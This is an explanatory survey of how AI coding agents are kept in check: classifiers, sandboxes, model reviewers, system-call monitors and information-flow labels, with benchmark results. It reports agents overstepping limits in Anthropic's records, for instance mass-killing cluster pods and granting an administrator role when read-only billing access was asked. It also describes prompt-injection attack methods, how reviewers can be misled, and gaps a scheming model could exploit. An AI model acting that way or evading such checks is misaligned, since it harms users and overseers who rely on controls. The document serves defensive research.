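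A secret usually has one proper recipient. By default, the classifier allows an agent to read a password from a project's settings file and send it to the service it unlocks, because the program couldn't work otherwise. It should block the agent from printing the same password into the conversation or copying it into another file. An allowlist that includes the service's host would let the agent send the password there, but it would also let the agent send that host any other password on the machine.

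Before an agent puts live customer details into a pull request (a proposal to merge changes, which other people read), the user must have named both the details and the recipient, even if the repository is private. Similarly, the user must name the source and the destination before the agent commits any content from sensitive stores, such as browser profiles and login keys.

The phrase "that repository's own work" also needs some interpretation. Anthropic's rules exclude anything the agent first read outside the repository, even if the user told the agent to bring it in. The classifier should therefore block an agent from copying a function from a company's private project into its public one. But the function may look like any other code, so the classifier has to work out where it came from using the agent's earlier tool calls, and it can't if those calls left no clear trace.

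### The list of places inside the classifier

To judge whether data should be sent somewhere, a model needs information about who owns the destination. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the working directory and the remotes that the repository had when the session started. Remotes are the saved addresses of the repository's copies on other machines, so an agent can't make a new destination trusted by adding its address during the session. Everything else counts as external, including the company's other repositories and its cloud storage, until someone lists it as trusted.

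The list has three groups of prose entries. *Context* entries describe the organisation, its cloud providers and its security arrangements. *Trust* entries name the repositories, domains, storage and services that count as internal. *Sensitivity* entries name what needs extra protection, such as production systems and databases of personal data, and can specify which audiences may receive data from a given location.

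If a trust entry is left empty, nothing is trusted, but an empty sensitivity entry falls back on a broad guess, such as judging a host by its name. Once an administrator names particular systems, the rules cover those systems and the guess no longer applies. Someone who lists one production system and forgets another may therefore leave the second with less protection than it had before.

An entry in prose can include a reason. *Configure auto mode* gives the example of a storage area where agents may write because its contents are deleted after seven days. A model could infer from that reason that the only copy of a report shouldn't be kept there. But a model may also interpret an entry in a way its author didn't intend. Anthropic provides a command that asks a model to look for ambiguous or redundant entries, a check that a list of hostnames doesn't need.

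Listing a service as trusted also permits less in this system than it does on a network allowlist. The agent can send data to the service, but the listing doesn't permit it to delete things there or change the service's credentials. A network allowlist can't distinguish between these actions if they all use the same connection.

The system's strictest rule, the one against exfiltration, still depends on a list of trusted destinations. A user can't get the classifier to approve an exfiltration, but adding a destination to the list changes whether sending data there counts as exfiltration. Anthropic recommends adding an entry when the classifier keeps blocking a destination that the agent needs throughout a task. If the entry is too broad, the classifier may judge the content carefully and still approve sending it to the wrong people.

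Anthropic has since based some decisions on content instead of location, and moved others from the model to code. At release, it told the classifier to block any push directly to a repository's main branch, whatever the push contained. The classifier now examines the contents of pushes and allows them to any branch of the working repository, except branches whose names indicate deployment or publication.

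According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier still decided in September 2026 whether to allow the deletion of critical folders, such as the user's home folder. By default, a fixed check now intercepts the deletions it recognises. In a terminal, Claude Code refuses the deletion if the user doesn't respond within two minutes.

The counting argument fits both changes. Hardly anyone wants an agent to delete their home folder, so $h_p$ is close to zero there and a rule based on location alone makes few mistakes. In teams that push directly to the main branch, most pushes are harmless but a few aren't, and the branch name doesn't show which.

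### Three actions stopped at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default, and the company has described three actions that the classifier stopped during this use. Anthropic chose these examples from its own records, so they don't show how often the classifier succeeds, but they allow a comparison with what a location-based rule would have done in each case.

In the first case, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an internal upload failed. A network allowlist that left out the site would have blocked this without any judgment about the report. Claude Code's sandbox would also have closed the connection by default, unless the classifier approved the host for that command. But if the team keeps its private repositories on the same site, a list of hostnames can't block the publication without also blocking ordinary pushes.

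In the second case, during a long session on a computing cluster, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of GPUs during training runs. A location-based rule could have stopped these commands only by forbidding all work on the cluster, including legitimate work.

A narrower location-based rule might have helped. If the agent's account could change only its own user's jobs, the cluster would have refused to delete anyone else's. But Anthropic doesn't say who owned the jobs, and the restriction wouldn't have protected jobs that belonged to the same user. The classifier's default rules instead compare what a command would affect with what the user named. They allow an agent to delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but block a command that would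 also delete others. A fixed limit on how many jobs one command may delete could also have caught this case, though that limit is based on the action's size rather than its location.

In the third case, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a cloud role that gives full administrative control of the account. The billing role and the administrator role belong to the same account, and the agent would assign either one through the same service, so a location-based rule would have allowed both or refused both. A fixed rule against assigning the administrator role by name would have worked here, but it would have missed a smaller mismatch, such as a role that can change billing settings when the user asked only to view them. To catch that, a check has to compare the role with the request. The classifier blocks grants of cloud permissions by default, but a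 specific request for billing access can lead it to allow the billing role and still block the administrator role.

An account without permission to assign administrator roles couldn't have made this mistake, whatever the classifier decided. Willison drew a similar lesson in August 2026, when auto mode became the default on most plans. He still preferred to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. He accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

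## The case for a boundary first and judgment only at the crossing

An agent that can't reach anything harmful also can't do some of its ordinary work, such as downloading a package, looking something up online or editing a file in a neighbouring folder. One answer is to combine the two kinds of rule. Code confines the agent to a sandbox, where it works without further checks, and a model judges only the agent's requests to act outside it.

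OpenAI built Codex's auto-review this way. Until April 2026, Codex users mostly chose between approving every crossing themselves and removing the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the constant prompts made the cautious option less safe than it looked. Some users switched to full access. Some approved commands they didn't understand, because they were tired of prompts or lacked the expertise. Others wrote exceptions that removed most of the boundary's protection. In OpenAI's traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command that begins with "python", and a Python command can do almost anything. A fair test of a model reviewer therefore compares it with tired or impatient users as well as careful ones.

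### How a request reaches the reviewer

Suppose Codex is fixing a bug, and the fix needs a package that isn't installed. The agent can edit the code and run the tests inside the sandbox, and no model examines those actions. The install command needs the network, which the sandbox closes by default, so the agent asks to run the command outside. Codex sends the request to the reviewer, a separate agent. If the reviewer approves, the install command runs outside the sandbox. The next command starts inside the sandbox again, with the network still closed.

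OpenAI says the same process applies to edits outside the permitted folders, a browser's first visit to a new site, and calls to outside services that need approval. Requests to control desktop applications still go to the user.

The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks for missing facts, though it rarely does. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive tool results or the agent's prose. Codex's reviewer may therefore have a file's contents rather than just its name, but it also receives any instructions an attacker planted there.

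OpenAI's policy directs the reviewer to block four kinds of action:

- sending private data or credentials to untrusted destinations
- searching for credentials, cookies or login sessions
- weakening security settings broadly or persistently
- destroying things when there is a significant risk of irreversible damage

According to OpenAI, the user's wishes also matter, because the reviewer can approve a high-risk action that the user has sufficiently authorised. The reviewer therefore applies a content-based rule, but whether it reviews an action at all depends mostly on the action's location.

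OpenAI calls auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". An approval doesn't add a folder to the writable list, turn on the network for later commands or weaken the protected paths. *Add guardian approval MVP*, a note on the code change for an early version, specifies that the reviewer runs in a read-only sandbox and can't request approvals, which limits its ability to make such changes itself. That version also treated a timeout or a malformed answer as a refusal.

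When mundane requests pile up, OpenAI recommends that people move the boundary by adding a specific folder or allowing a specific command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve such requests. OpenAI does this in its own settings, where fixed rules let Codex view pull requests and inspect a computing cluster outside the sandbox without review, because the wording of those commands shows that they are read-only.

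An organisation can also replace part of the reviewer's policy, and its version takes precedence over a user's. In Claude Code, by contrast, a developer's exception can override the company's soft denial. A Codex user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

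### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues use a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal deployment to show how the work is divided. They call the snapshot illustrative, and the proportions depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox's settings.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
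| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests to leave the sandbox, while auto-review did so for three. This 240-fold reduction is in line with the company's general estimate of about 200-fold. The reviewer denied about 1% of the requests it considered, or 0.07% of all actions, and more than half of those denials didn't need the user's attention.

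These counts don't show how many of the verdicts were right. Some of the 713 approved actions may have been dangerous, and some of the 9,280 unreviewed ones may have done damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI measured the reviewer's recall separately, mainly on synthetic cases, and reported about 90% to 99% depending on the danger. The snapshot is better evidence about interruptions, since a person can count those without deciding which actions were safe.

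Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's reviewer trades determinism for expressivity. It can weigh circumstances that no fixed rule mentions, but nobody can prove what it will decide. In tests by people and automated attackers, they found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving a command. They are working on fixes but don't expect this class of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

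### AgentBouncer and the system call

Codex's reviewer usually judges a command before it runs. A command that looks harmless can start a malicious script, and the reviewer may not be able to tell from the command or the conversation what the script will do. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) therefore puts the model at a lower level. It examines *system calls*, the requests a running program makes to the kernel when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to the network.

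AgentBouncer turns each system call into an access request with three parts: an operation, a resource such as a file, and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. The kernel holds the call until AgentBouncer reaches a verdict. AgentBouncer goes through these steps in order and stops at the first that gives an answer:

1. It looks for an earlier verdict by the model on the same request during the same task.
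2. It checks a fixed list of patterns. The default list has 60 entries, all of them permissions, for things like system programs and shared libraries.
3. It checks whether the model has already approved a whole folder that contains the resource.
4. It asks the model.

The model judges whether the task needs the access and whether the access is safe. It should always refuse an unsafe request. For other requests, the less clear the need, the clearer it must be that the access is safe. Joos and Pradel give the example of a program that adds a line to the user's shell startup file. The model should allow this if the user asked for a change to the shell's search path, but refuse it if the user asked for an update to a project's README.

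Like Claude Code's sandbox, AgentBouncer sends outside traffic through a proxy. AgentBouncer's proxy also decrypts web requests, so the model can examine the full address and the content as well as the hostname.

A refused system call fails with a permission error while the rest of the command continues. AgentBouncer also reports the refused call to the agent, so the agent can avoid the same problem later.

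In tests without attacks, an average task produced 28,167 of these decisions, and the model made only 7.8. The fixed list settled almost 97%, and earlier verdicts settled nearly all the rest. Joos and Pradel calculate that without these shortcuts, each task would take the model more than 25 hours and cost about $13. An agent makes only a few dozen tool calls per task, so a model could review them all, but there are so many system calls that code has to check them first.

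### What AgentBouncer stopped

Joos and Pradel combined 85 malicious goals with real programming tasks and tried each goal in four ways, making 340 attacks. They planted an instruction in the task, supplied a tool that did more than its description stated, put a malicious script on the machine, or altered the repository so that running its code triggered the attack. For comparison, they ran the same agent unsupervised and with several earlier defences.

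| Defence | How it decides | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved (no attack) | Harmless tool calls it made fail (no attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no check | 99.4% | 71.5% | none |
| AgentSpec | fixed rules on the text of a call | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | a small safety model judges each call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Drift | models compare each call with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
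| AgentSentinel | a model judges events after they occur | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | fixed list, then a model, before each system call | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | fixed list only | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

AgentBouncer solved slightly more tasks than the unsupervised agent, a difference of little more than one task in 85. It raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. With a different model in both roles, the share of successful attacks fell to 7.65%. These results come from the system's own developers, who also had to adapt two of the rival defences to work with an agent that runs arbitrary shell commands.

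The last row shows the effect of removing the model from a system designed to depend on it. The default list doesn't permit writing to the repository, so without the model the agent couldn't save a change to the code it was supposed to repair. Codex's sandbox allows such edits from the start. The study didn't include an ordinary sandbox for comparison, so the row doesn't establish that a fixed boundary is useless on its own.

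An ordinary sandbox might have done well against many of the attacks. In Joos and Pradel's running example, a tool checks a patch as advertised and then silently deletes a system file. Drift allowed the call because nothing in it looked wrong, and AgentSentinel ended the process after the file was gone. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its task. A sandbox that limits writing to the project folder would also have blocked the deletion, without using a model, provided the tool ran inside the sandbox.

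Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer consisted of a step that isn't clearly malicious by itself, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Five others wrote malicious code to the shell startup file. AgentBouncer showed the model which file the program was trying to change but not what it would write there, so a check designed to judge content had to rely on little more than a location.

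Location also explains many of AgentBouncer's mistaken refusals. In the runs with attacks, 79% of these refusals were for the file that lists a machine's user accounts. Common commands open this file to look up a name but still work if they can't. The model's instructions list this file among those to refuse unless the task explicitly requires them.

### Which check comes first

Claude Code and Codex both combine a reviewer with a sandbox, but in a different order. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews most shell commands first, and the sandbox, if it is on, then confines the approved ones. Codex starts with the sandbox, and its reviewer considers only actions that need to leave it.

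The difference matters when an agent does harm inside the project. Suppose it runs a command that deletes a folder of unsaved notes from the working directory. Codex allows this without review because the folder is inside the boundary. Unless one of the user's rules allows the command, Claude Code sends it to the classifier, which can check whether the user asked for the deletion.

A simple model shows the cost of each order. Let $d_{\text{in}}$ be the number of dangerous actions inside the boundary, $d_{\text{out}}$ the number that require a crossing, and $\beta$ the model's false negative rate. If the model reviews only crossings, the number of dangerous actions that go ahead is

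$$d_{\text{in}} + \beta\, d_{\text{out}}$$

Reviewing every action with the same accuracy lets through $\beta\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ dangerous actions. This stops $(1-\beta)\,d_{\text{in}}$ more of them than reviewing only at the crossing, but it also adds mistaken blocks in proportion to the harmless actions inside the boundary, which far outnumber the dangerous ones there.

Suppose that five of the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox in OpenAI's snapshot were dangerous, and that a model reviewing them all had a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would stop four or five dangerous actions and about 93 harmless ones. That review is worthwhile if the sandbox contains the only copy of something valuable, but not if the worst outcome is losing an afternoon's work that version control can restore. Anthropic's auto mode falls between reviewing every action and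 reviewing only those that cross the boundary, since it exempts read-only tools and ordinary file edits in the project.

Joos and Pradel object to Claude Code's order for another reason. They list auto mode among the defences that judge only the prompt and the tool calls, and argue that such defences miss malicious code hidden behind a harmless-looking command. However, they didn't test auto mode. If the user also turns on Claude Code's sandbox, it checks where the command reads, writes and connects, but nothing else the command does. Codex's sandbox makes the same kind of check by default.

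### Inside the boundary and after an approval

The reviewer can't stop harm that doesn't require the agent to cross the boundary, and OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that such harm is possible. In its example, an agent stays inside the sandbox but puts malicious code into a software package installed in the project folder. The change may not appear among the edits that the user reviews, and the user's own editor, which Codex doesn't control, may later run the package outside the sandbox.

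OpenAI closes some similar routes by making parts of the project folder read-only, including Codex's settings and the scripts that run automatically when someone uses the repository. It can't close them all without stopping the agent from working. OpenAI also lets sandboxed commands read most of the computer, because compilers and build tools depend on files outside the project. An agent can therefore read an access key without any review. The closed network prevents the agent from uploading the key directly, but if the agent asks to contact an unfamiliar site, only the reviewer can prevent it from sending the key there.

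Trębacz and colleagues add that auto-review isn't meant to protect against a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks benign, so they recommend other kinds of monitoring for this. OpenAI keeps logs of what Codex does, and when a security alert goes off, another AI system compares the agent's actions with the original request and reports to the security team. This can cover actions that auto-review never checked, but only after they have happened.

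The weakness at the crossing is a mistaken approval. The agent asks for approval because the sandbox blocks a command, so Codex runs the approved command outside the sandbox. For that command, the reviewer's verdict replaces the boundary, so something can go wrong without both layers failing. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a test system with the same property, although its model-facing check comes before the sandbox. The sandbox has no network connection, so when the check permits an outgoing request, the software around the agent sends it directly from the host machine.

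Claude Code keeps more of the second layer when its sandbox is on, because an approved command normally still runs under the file and network limits. Those limits don't cover hosts that the classifier approves for the command, or commands that Claude Code retries outside the sandbox after a block.

The harm a mistaken approval can do depends on what the model approved. In Codex, the model approves a whole command, and any programs that the command starts can also run outside the sandbox, but the next command runs inside it again. In AgentBouncer, the model approves a single kind of access, which limits the immediate damage, but the system reuses that approval until the task ends. The model can also extend an approval to a folder. In one test, it let a harmless search read a file about the computer's processor, then approved reading everything in the system folder above it. A malicious tool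 later read a kernel setting in that folder without another review. Reused approvals like this accounted for two of the 36 successful attacks.

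## The case for content rules that code can enforce

Auto mode, auto-review and AgentBouncer all use a language model when a decision depends on what the data is. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that a verdict that is only probably correct isn't good enough for uses such as banking and medicine. They want a fixed program to make the decision and to take content into account. Such a program can't understand a document, so it needs another way to establish what the document is.

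### Looking for patterns in the text

Companies use data-loss prevention tools to scan outgoing email and uploads, and these tools have traditionally looked for patterns. A payment card number, for example, usually has sixteen digits, the last of which is a check digit calculated from the others. A program can detect such a number and block the message that contains it. The same method works for access keys with a recognisable format and for exact matches to listed phrases.

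Content rules that code can enforce work badly for information without a fixed form. Suppose a company has a confidential plan to close its Leeds office in March. A program could look for the plan's exact wording, or for "Leeds" near "close", but an agent summarising the plan might write that the northern team has until spring. That would reveal the secret without using any of the listed words. Agents routinely reword text in ordinary work, so this can happen without an attacker. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, call content filters a useful extra defence but note that paraphrase can defeat them.

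Lee and Lee's data-sharing system has the same limit. An agent drafts a description of how a company's records are organised, and code rejects any draft that contains a literal value from those records. Lee and Lee acknowledge that this check doesn't catch values the agent has encoded or split up.

### Labels that follow the data

In information-flow control, each piece of data carries a label. Software passes the label on to anything the agent derives from that data, whether by quoting, summarising or translating it, so the method doesn't depend on wording. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of this in 1976. Costa and colleagues apply it to AI agents, using two kinds of label. A *confidentiality* label lists the people who may read the data, and an *integrity* label records whether its source is trusted.

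When an agent combines data, the labels combine in the cautious direction. Let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be the sets of people who may read each source. Only people who belong to every set may read the result, and the result counts as trusted only if every source does. Before a tool sends the result to a set of recipients $R$, code checks that

$$R \subseteq A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

The agent may send the result only if every recipient is allowed to read every source. This condition, applied to a single source, blocked the push to the public repository.

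For example, Ana and Ben may read a salary file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a project plan. An agent uses both to write a staffing summary, whose permitted readers are

$$\{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}\} \cap \{\text{Ben}, \text{Chloe}, \text{Dev}\} = \{\text{Ben}\}$$

The agent is allowed to email the summary to Ben. If it adds Chloe as a recipient, the code blocks the email, because Chloe isn't allowed to read the salary file. Rewording the summary doesn't change this, since its label depends on what the agent read, not on what it wrote.

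For the same reason, the program blocks the summary even if it contains nothing about salaries. A language model's output can depend on anything in its input, and the program can't reliably determine which parts affected the output, so it treats them all as if they did. Claude Code's classifier, which applies prose rules about confidential material, could in principle let the harmless summary through.

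The integrity label deals with prompt injection. In Costa and colleagues' system, an agent can take a consequential action, such as paying someone, only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice. If the agent has just read an email from a stranger, code blocks the payment, whether or not the email contains a planted instruction.

The rule about readers, used alone, stops the agent from sending data to anyone who may not read it, but a planted instruction can still make the agent act. With only the rule about trust, the agent can send data to an unlisted reader as long as nothing untrusted led it to do so. Costa and colleagues treat this disclosure as intentional, because the user's own messages count as trusted. A company can therefore choose whether a user's request should override the list of readers.

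### What the planner sees

Under these rules, once an ordinary agent reads one untrusted email, its whole conversation is treated as untrusted, and code blocks every later action that requires trust. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted data away from the *planner*, the model that chooses what the agent does.

Debenedetti and colleagues developed CaMeL in a project led by Google DeepMind, building on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the original system works. One model, the planner, turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step requires reading an email or a web page, the interpreter gives the text to a second, *quarantined* model that has no tools.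 The interpreter stores each result as a variable, tagged with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags before every tool call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a manager. The planner writes a program that fetches the emails, passes them to the quarantined model and sends the output to the manager. The planner never sees the emails, so an instruction planted in one can't add a step to the program. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model leave it blank.

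FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planner chooses each step after seeing the results so far. Software tracks a label for the whole conversation and for each stored value. If a tool returns a result with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, FIDES replaces the result with the name of a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or open it and accept the more restrictive label for the conversation.

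Some tasks depend on what the hidden data contains. If a user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in recent emails, the planner's next step depends on whether there is one. FIDES can have a quarantined model check and restrict its output to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it carries only one bit, and a policy may accept it because a single bit is unlikely to contain an attack. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting's details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading.

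Girrens and Wang (2026) point out a weakness in CaMeL's richer tags in *SPA*. Each tool has its own policy about which sources and readers it accepts, so the guarantee depends on people writing every policy correctly and completely. A uniform rule about labels is cruder but gives people fewer chances to make a mistake.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) accounts, with attacks planted in the data that the agent reads. In Costa and colleagues' tests, 152 attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o with no defence, 21 succeeded against FIDES without its label checks, and none succeeded with the checks. These counts exclude successes that the researchers thought the benchmark had recorded wrongly.

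The AgentDojo benchmark has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. That was a reasonable way to test enforcement, but a real administrator doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

The checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 84% for an unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES, in a simple average over the four kinds of account. Costa and colleagues emphasise the comparison with an ordinary agent under the same kind of checks, which completed 42%. When they replaced GPT-4o with o1, a model that reasons before answering, FIDES's lead over that agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Most of FIDES's failures with GPT-4o were refusals that the policy was designed to produce. For example, many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the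 integrity rule forbids.

Accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, reran it and found a large drop in tasks completed, though they were comparing it with their own system. No attack succeeded, but with the model Qwen3-max, CaMeL completed 43.1% of tasks, compared with 66.3% for the unprotected agent, and took about thirteen times as long. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at writing code.

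Two tests from 2026 found similar or larger losses. One tested Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, in which the planner writes a complete plan and code checks every label in it before any tool runs. If the check fails, the task ends. The baseline was the same planner with the label checks turned off. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared FIDES's label policy with one based on *provenance*, the record of where data came from. Its baseline was an agent that already had AgentDojo's built-in defence.

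| Checks added | Tested by | Tasks completed without them | Tasks completed with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | 84% | 50% |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| SPA's label checks | Girrens and Wang | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| FIDES's label policy | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| Provenance policy | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 83.7% | 62.5% |

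The tests used different models and set-ups, so the results can't be used to rank the systems. But every label-based check in the table caused a drop of at least 23 percentage points.

The benefit was also small for SPA. With the label checks off, only four of 949 attacks succeeded, because the planner never saw the planted text. Turning the checks on stopped those four but reduced task completion by 24 points. This comparison somewhat understates the value of labels, because most of the attacks planted instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. Labels matter more when the plan is right but an attacker has supplied one of the values. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent saves an invoice on Monday that contains the attacker's account number, then pays it on Tuesday.

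SPA also covers a kind of leak that FIDES does not. Suppose a plan emails Chloe only if Ana's salary exceeds some limit. Even if the email doesn't mention the salary, Chloe can infer something about it from receiving the email. SPA therefore gives every step in a conditional branch the label of the condition. Costa and colleagues chose not to do this in FIDES because they thought it would rule out too much ordinary work.

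None of AgentDojo's accounts gives the agent a shell. A single shell command can read dozens of files and mix their contents, so software would have to track every file to label the output correctly. Its results may therefore not generalize well to programming agents.

### The origin of each argument

Li and colleagues' own system, ToolFence, reduced task completion far less. With Qwen3-max, it also stopped every attack in AgentDojo, and it completed 64.3% of tasks, two percentage points below the unprotected agent. ToolFence checks whether each sensitive argument in a tool call, such as a recipient or an amount, came from where the user said it should, rather than treating everything an agent derives from outside data as suspect.

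Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the number of times the agent may use it, and the required origin of each sensitive argument. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the amount and recipient must come from that file. Code then checks every tool call against the list. It blocks a payment to an account mentioned in another message, even if the tool and the amount are correct.

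If the list leaves out a step that the task needs, a model acting as judge reviews the proposal, and software gives it the required source of each argument. In a version where the judge reviews individual calls, the software reports whether each value appears in the user's request, came from a particular tool's output, or was produced by the agent. The judge's instructions treat a sensitive value produced by the agent as a reason to refuse. The judge can still be wrong about what the task requires, but it doesn't have to guess where an account number came from. If it approves the proposal, code still checks the actual values before the call runs.

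Both parts mattered in a test on another benchmark with Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the checks on arguments raised the share of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the judge hardly changed that share, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

ToolFence did much worse against attacks that spread their instructions over several records, so that a harmful action looked like a necessary step. On a benchmark of such attacks with Qwen3-max, 29.4% succeeded against ToolFence, compared with 35.2% against CaMeL and 76.3% against the unprotected agent. ToolFence also can't help when the user supplies the bad value. In a separate test, it accepted five of 285 unauthorised proposals, all from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

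Tracking an argument's origin doesn't establish who may read the data. A user might ask an agent to push a commit to a public repository and overlook the planning document inside it. The destination matches the request, so a check on origin would allow the push. If the document had a label listing its permitted readers, code that enforced the label would stop the push.

### Classification labels in Box

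Companies already label files for other purposes, and some products besides Microsoft's Copilot use those labels to limit agents. Box, which stores documents for businesses, offers "Agent Guardrails" for the custom agents its customers build. The guardrails currently cover three actions: uploading a file, uploading a new version of a file and creating a note. For each action, an administrator can allow only items with certain classification labels, or block only items with certain labels. Another setting blocks the action at any location that is public, open to outside collaborators or owned by another organisation.

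These rules need no model, and an administrator can read them quickly. But they apply to the file or folder that the agent would change. Box doesn't describe any label that stays with information after the agent reads it. An agent could therefore read a confidential file and put a summary of it in an unlabelled folder, as long as the rules permit writing there. In practice, these are location-based rules that identify locations by their labels and by who can open them. They are still more useful than a list of folder names that someone has to keep up to date.

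The guardrails also depend on the people who set them up. A customer must first configure classification labels. The company-wide defaults apply only to new agents, and whoever builds an agent can change them.

### Who supplies the labels

All these systems need correct labels, which software can sometimes infer. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, though they note that someone may have shared it more widely. Software has fewer clues for labeling a planning document on a company drive.

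Someone must also label each tool in advance with how sensitive its output will be. One tool in Kravchenko and colleagues' tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone in a single call. Code that checks only the data the agent already holds approves this call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. If nobody has labeled a tool, APPA marks its output "unknown" and lets the agent keep working with it. When a later action depends on the missing label, APPA tries to determine the label by an approved method and refuses the action if that fails.

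Anyone who can reclassify data can change what a policy permits without editing its text. Lee and Lee made 90 single edits to a data-sharing agreement and the classifications it relied on. Six of these edits only moved a field into a different class, and all six changed what the system authorised. An automatic check that compared the old and new policy text flagged none of them. Lee and Lee conclude that a change of classification needs the same review as a change of policy.

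### When nothing may be sent

Labels that combine cautiously can only get stricter. Each new source can remove permitted readers but can't add any, and one untrusted source makes everything derived from it untrusted. Suppose the agent has read the project plan, which Chloe may read, and the salary file, which she may not. Ben asks it to email her the project's deadline. The deadline came from the plan, but if both files are in the planner's conversation, code refuses the email. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data can never reverse such a refusal.

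Hiding data in variables postpones the problem. With APPA, the agent instead examines an untrusted page in a temporary branch of its session. The branch can return only an answer of a fixed form, such as one item from a short list, and the main session keeps its old label. A planted instruction can still make the branch return the wrong item. Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on the OWASP AgentThreatBench benchmark and a set of company workflows, and report that it completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs.

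Some work requires an exception to the rules, such as sending a customer a figure from an internal file. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a programming language for agents with labels built in, found that even some benchmark tasks needed softer rules. The language makes programmers write each relaxation explicitly. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a person can approve releasing a particular piece of data to a particular destination once, before a deadline. APPA lets a fixed rule, a person or a language model approve one exact call, within limits that an administrator set beforehand. The approval doesn't change any labels, so the next call faces the same check.

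If a person decides whether to allow each exception, the approval prompts return. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore counts how often an agent needs human approval as well as how many tasks it completes. Its system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and shows the planner the labels and policies so it can look for a way to do the task without an exception. On tasks where the next step depends on what the data contains, Prudentia requested human approval much less often than FIDES.

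If a model makes the decision, the rule is again exposed to the model's errors, though code can limit their effects. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model point to evidence that a message contains sensitive material, but the model can't authorise a release by itself. Costa and colleagues mention a riskier shortcut, in which a system relabels an untrusted document as trusted if a prompt-injection detector finds nothing in it. Code would still always enforce the new label, but the label would be only as reliable as the detector.

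## Whether people can know in advance what will be allowed

Code enforces a detector's label reliably, but nobody can say beforehand which label a document will get. Calling a check "predictable" can therefore mean at least three things:

- *Repeatability*: the same action gets the same verdict each time.
- *Foresight*: an operator (the person or company running the agent) can state the verdict before the agent attempts the action.
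- *Auditability*: an auditor can establish afterwards that the verdict was the one the rules required.

A check can pass one of these tests and fail another. A program that blocks hosts on a secret list is repeatable, but its users can't foresee what it will block.

### Rules, standards and precision

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, while a court decides a standard's content afterwards, when applying it. For example, a rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would forbid releasing hazardous substances and leave the court to decide which ones those are. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to use because both the court and everyone who wants to comply must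 work out what they require.

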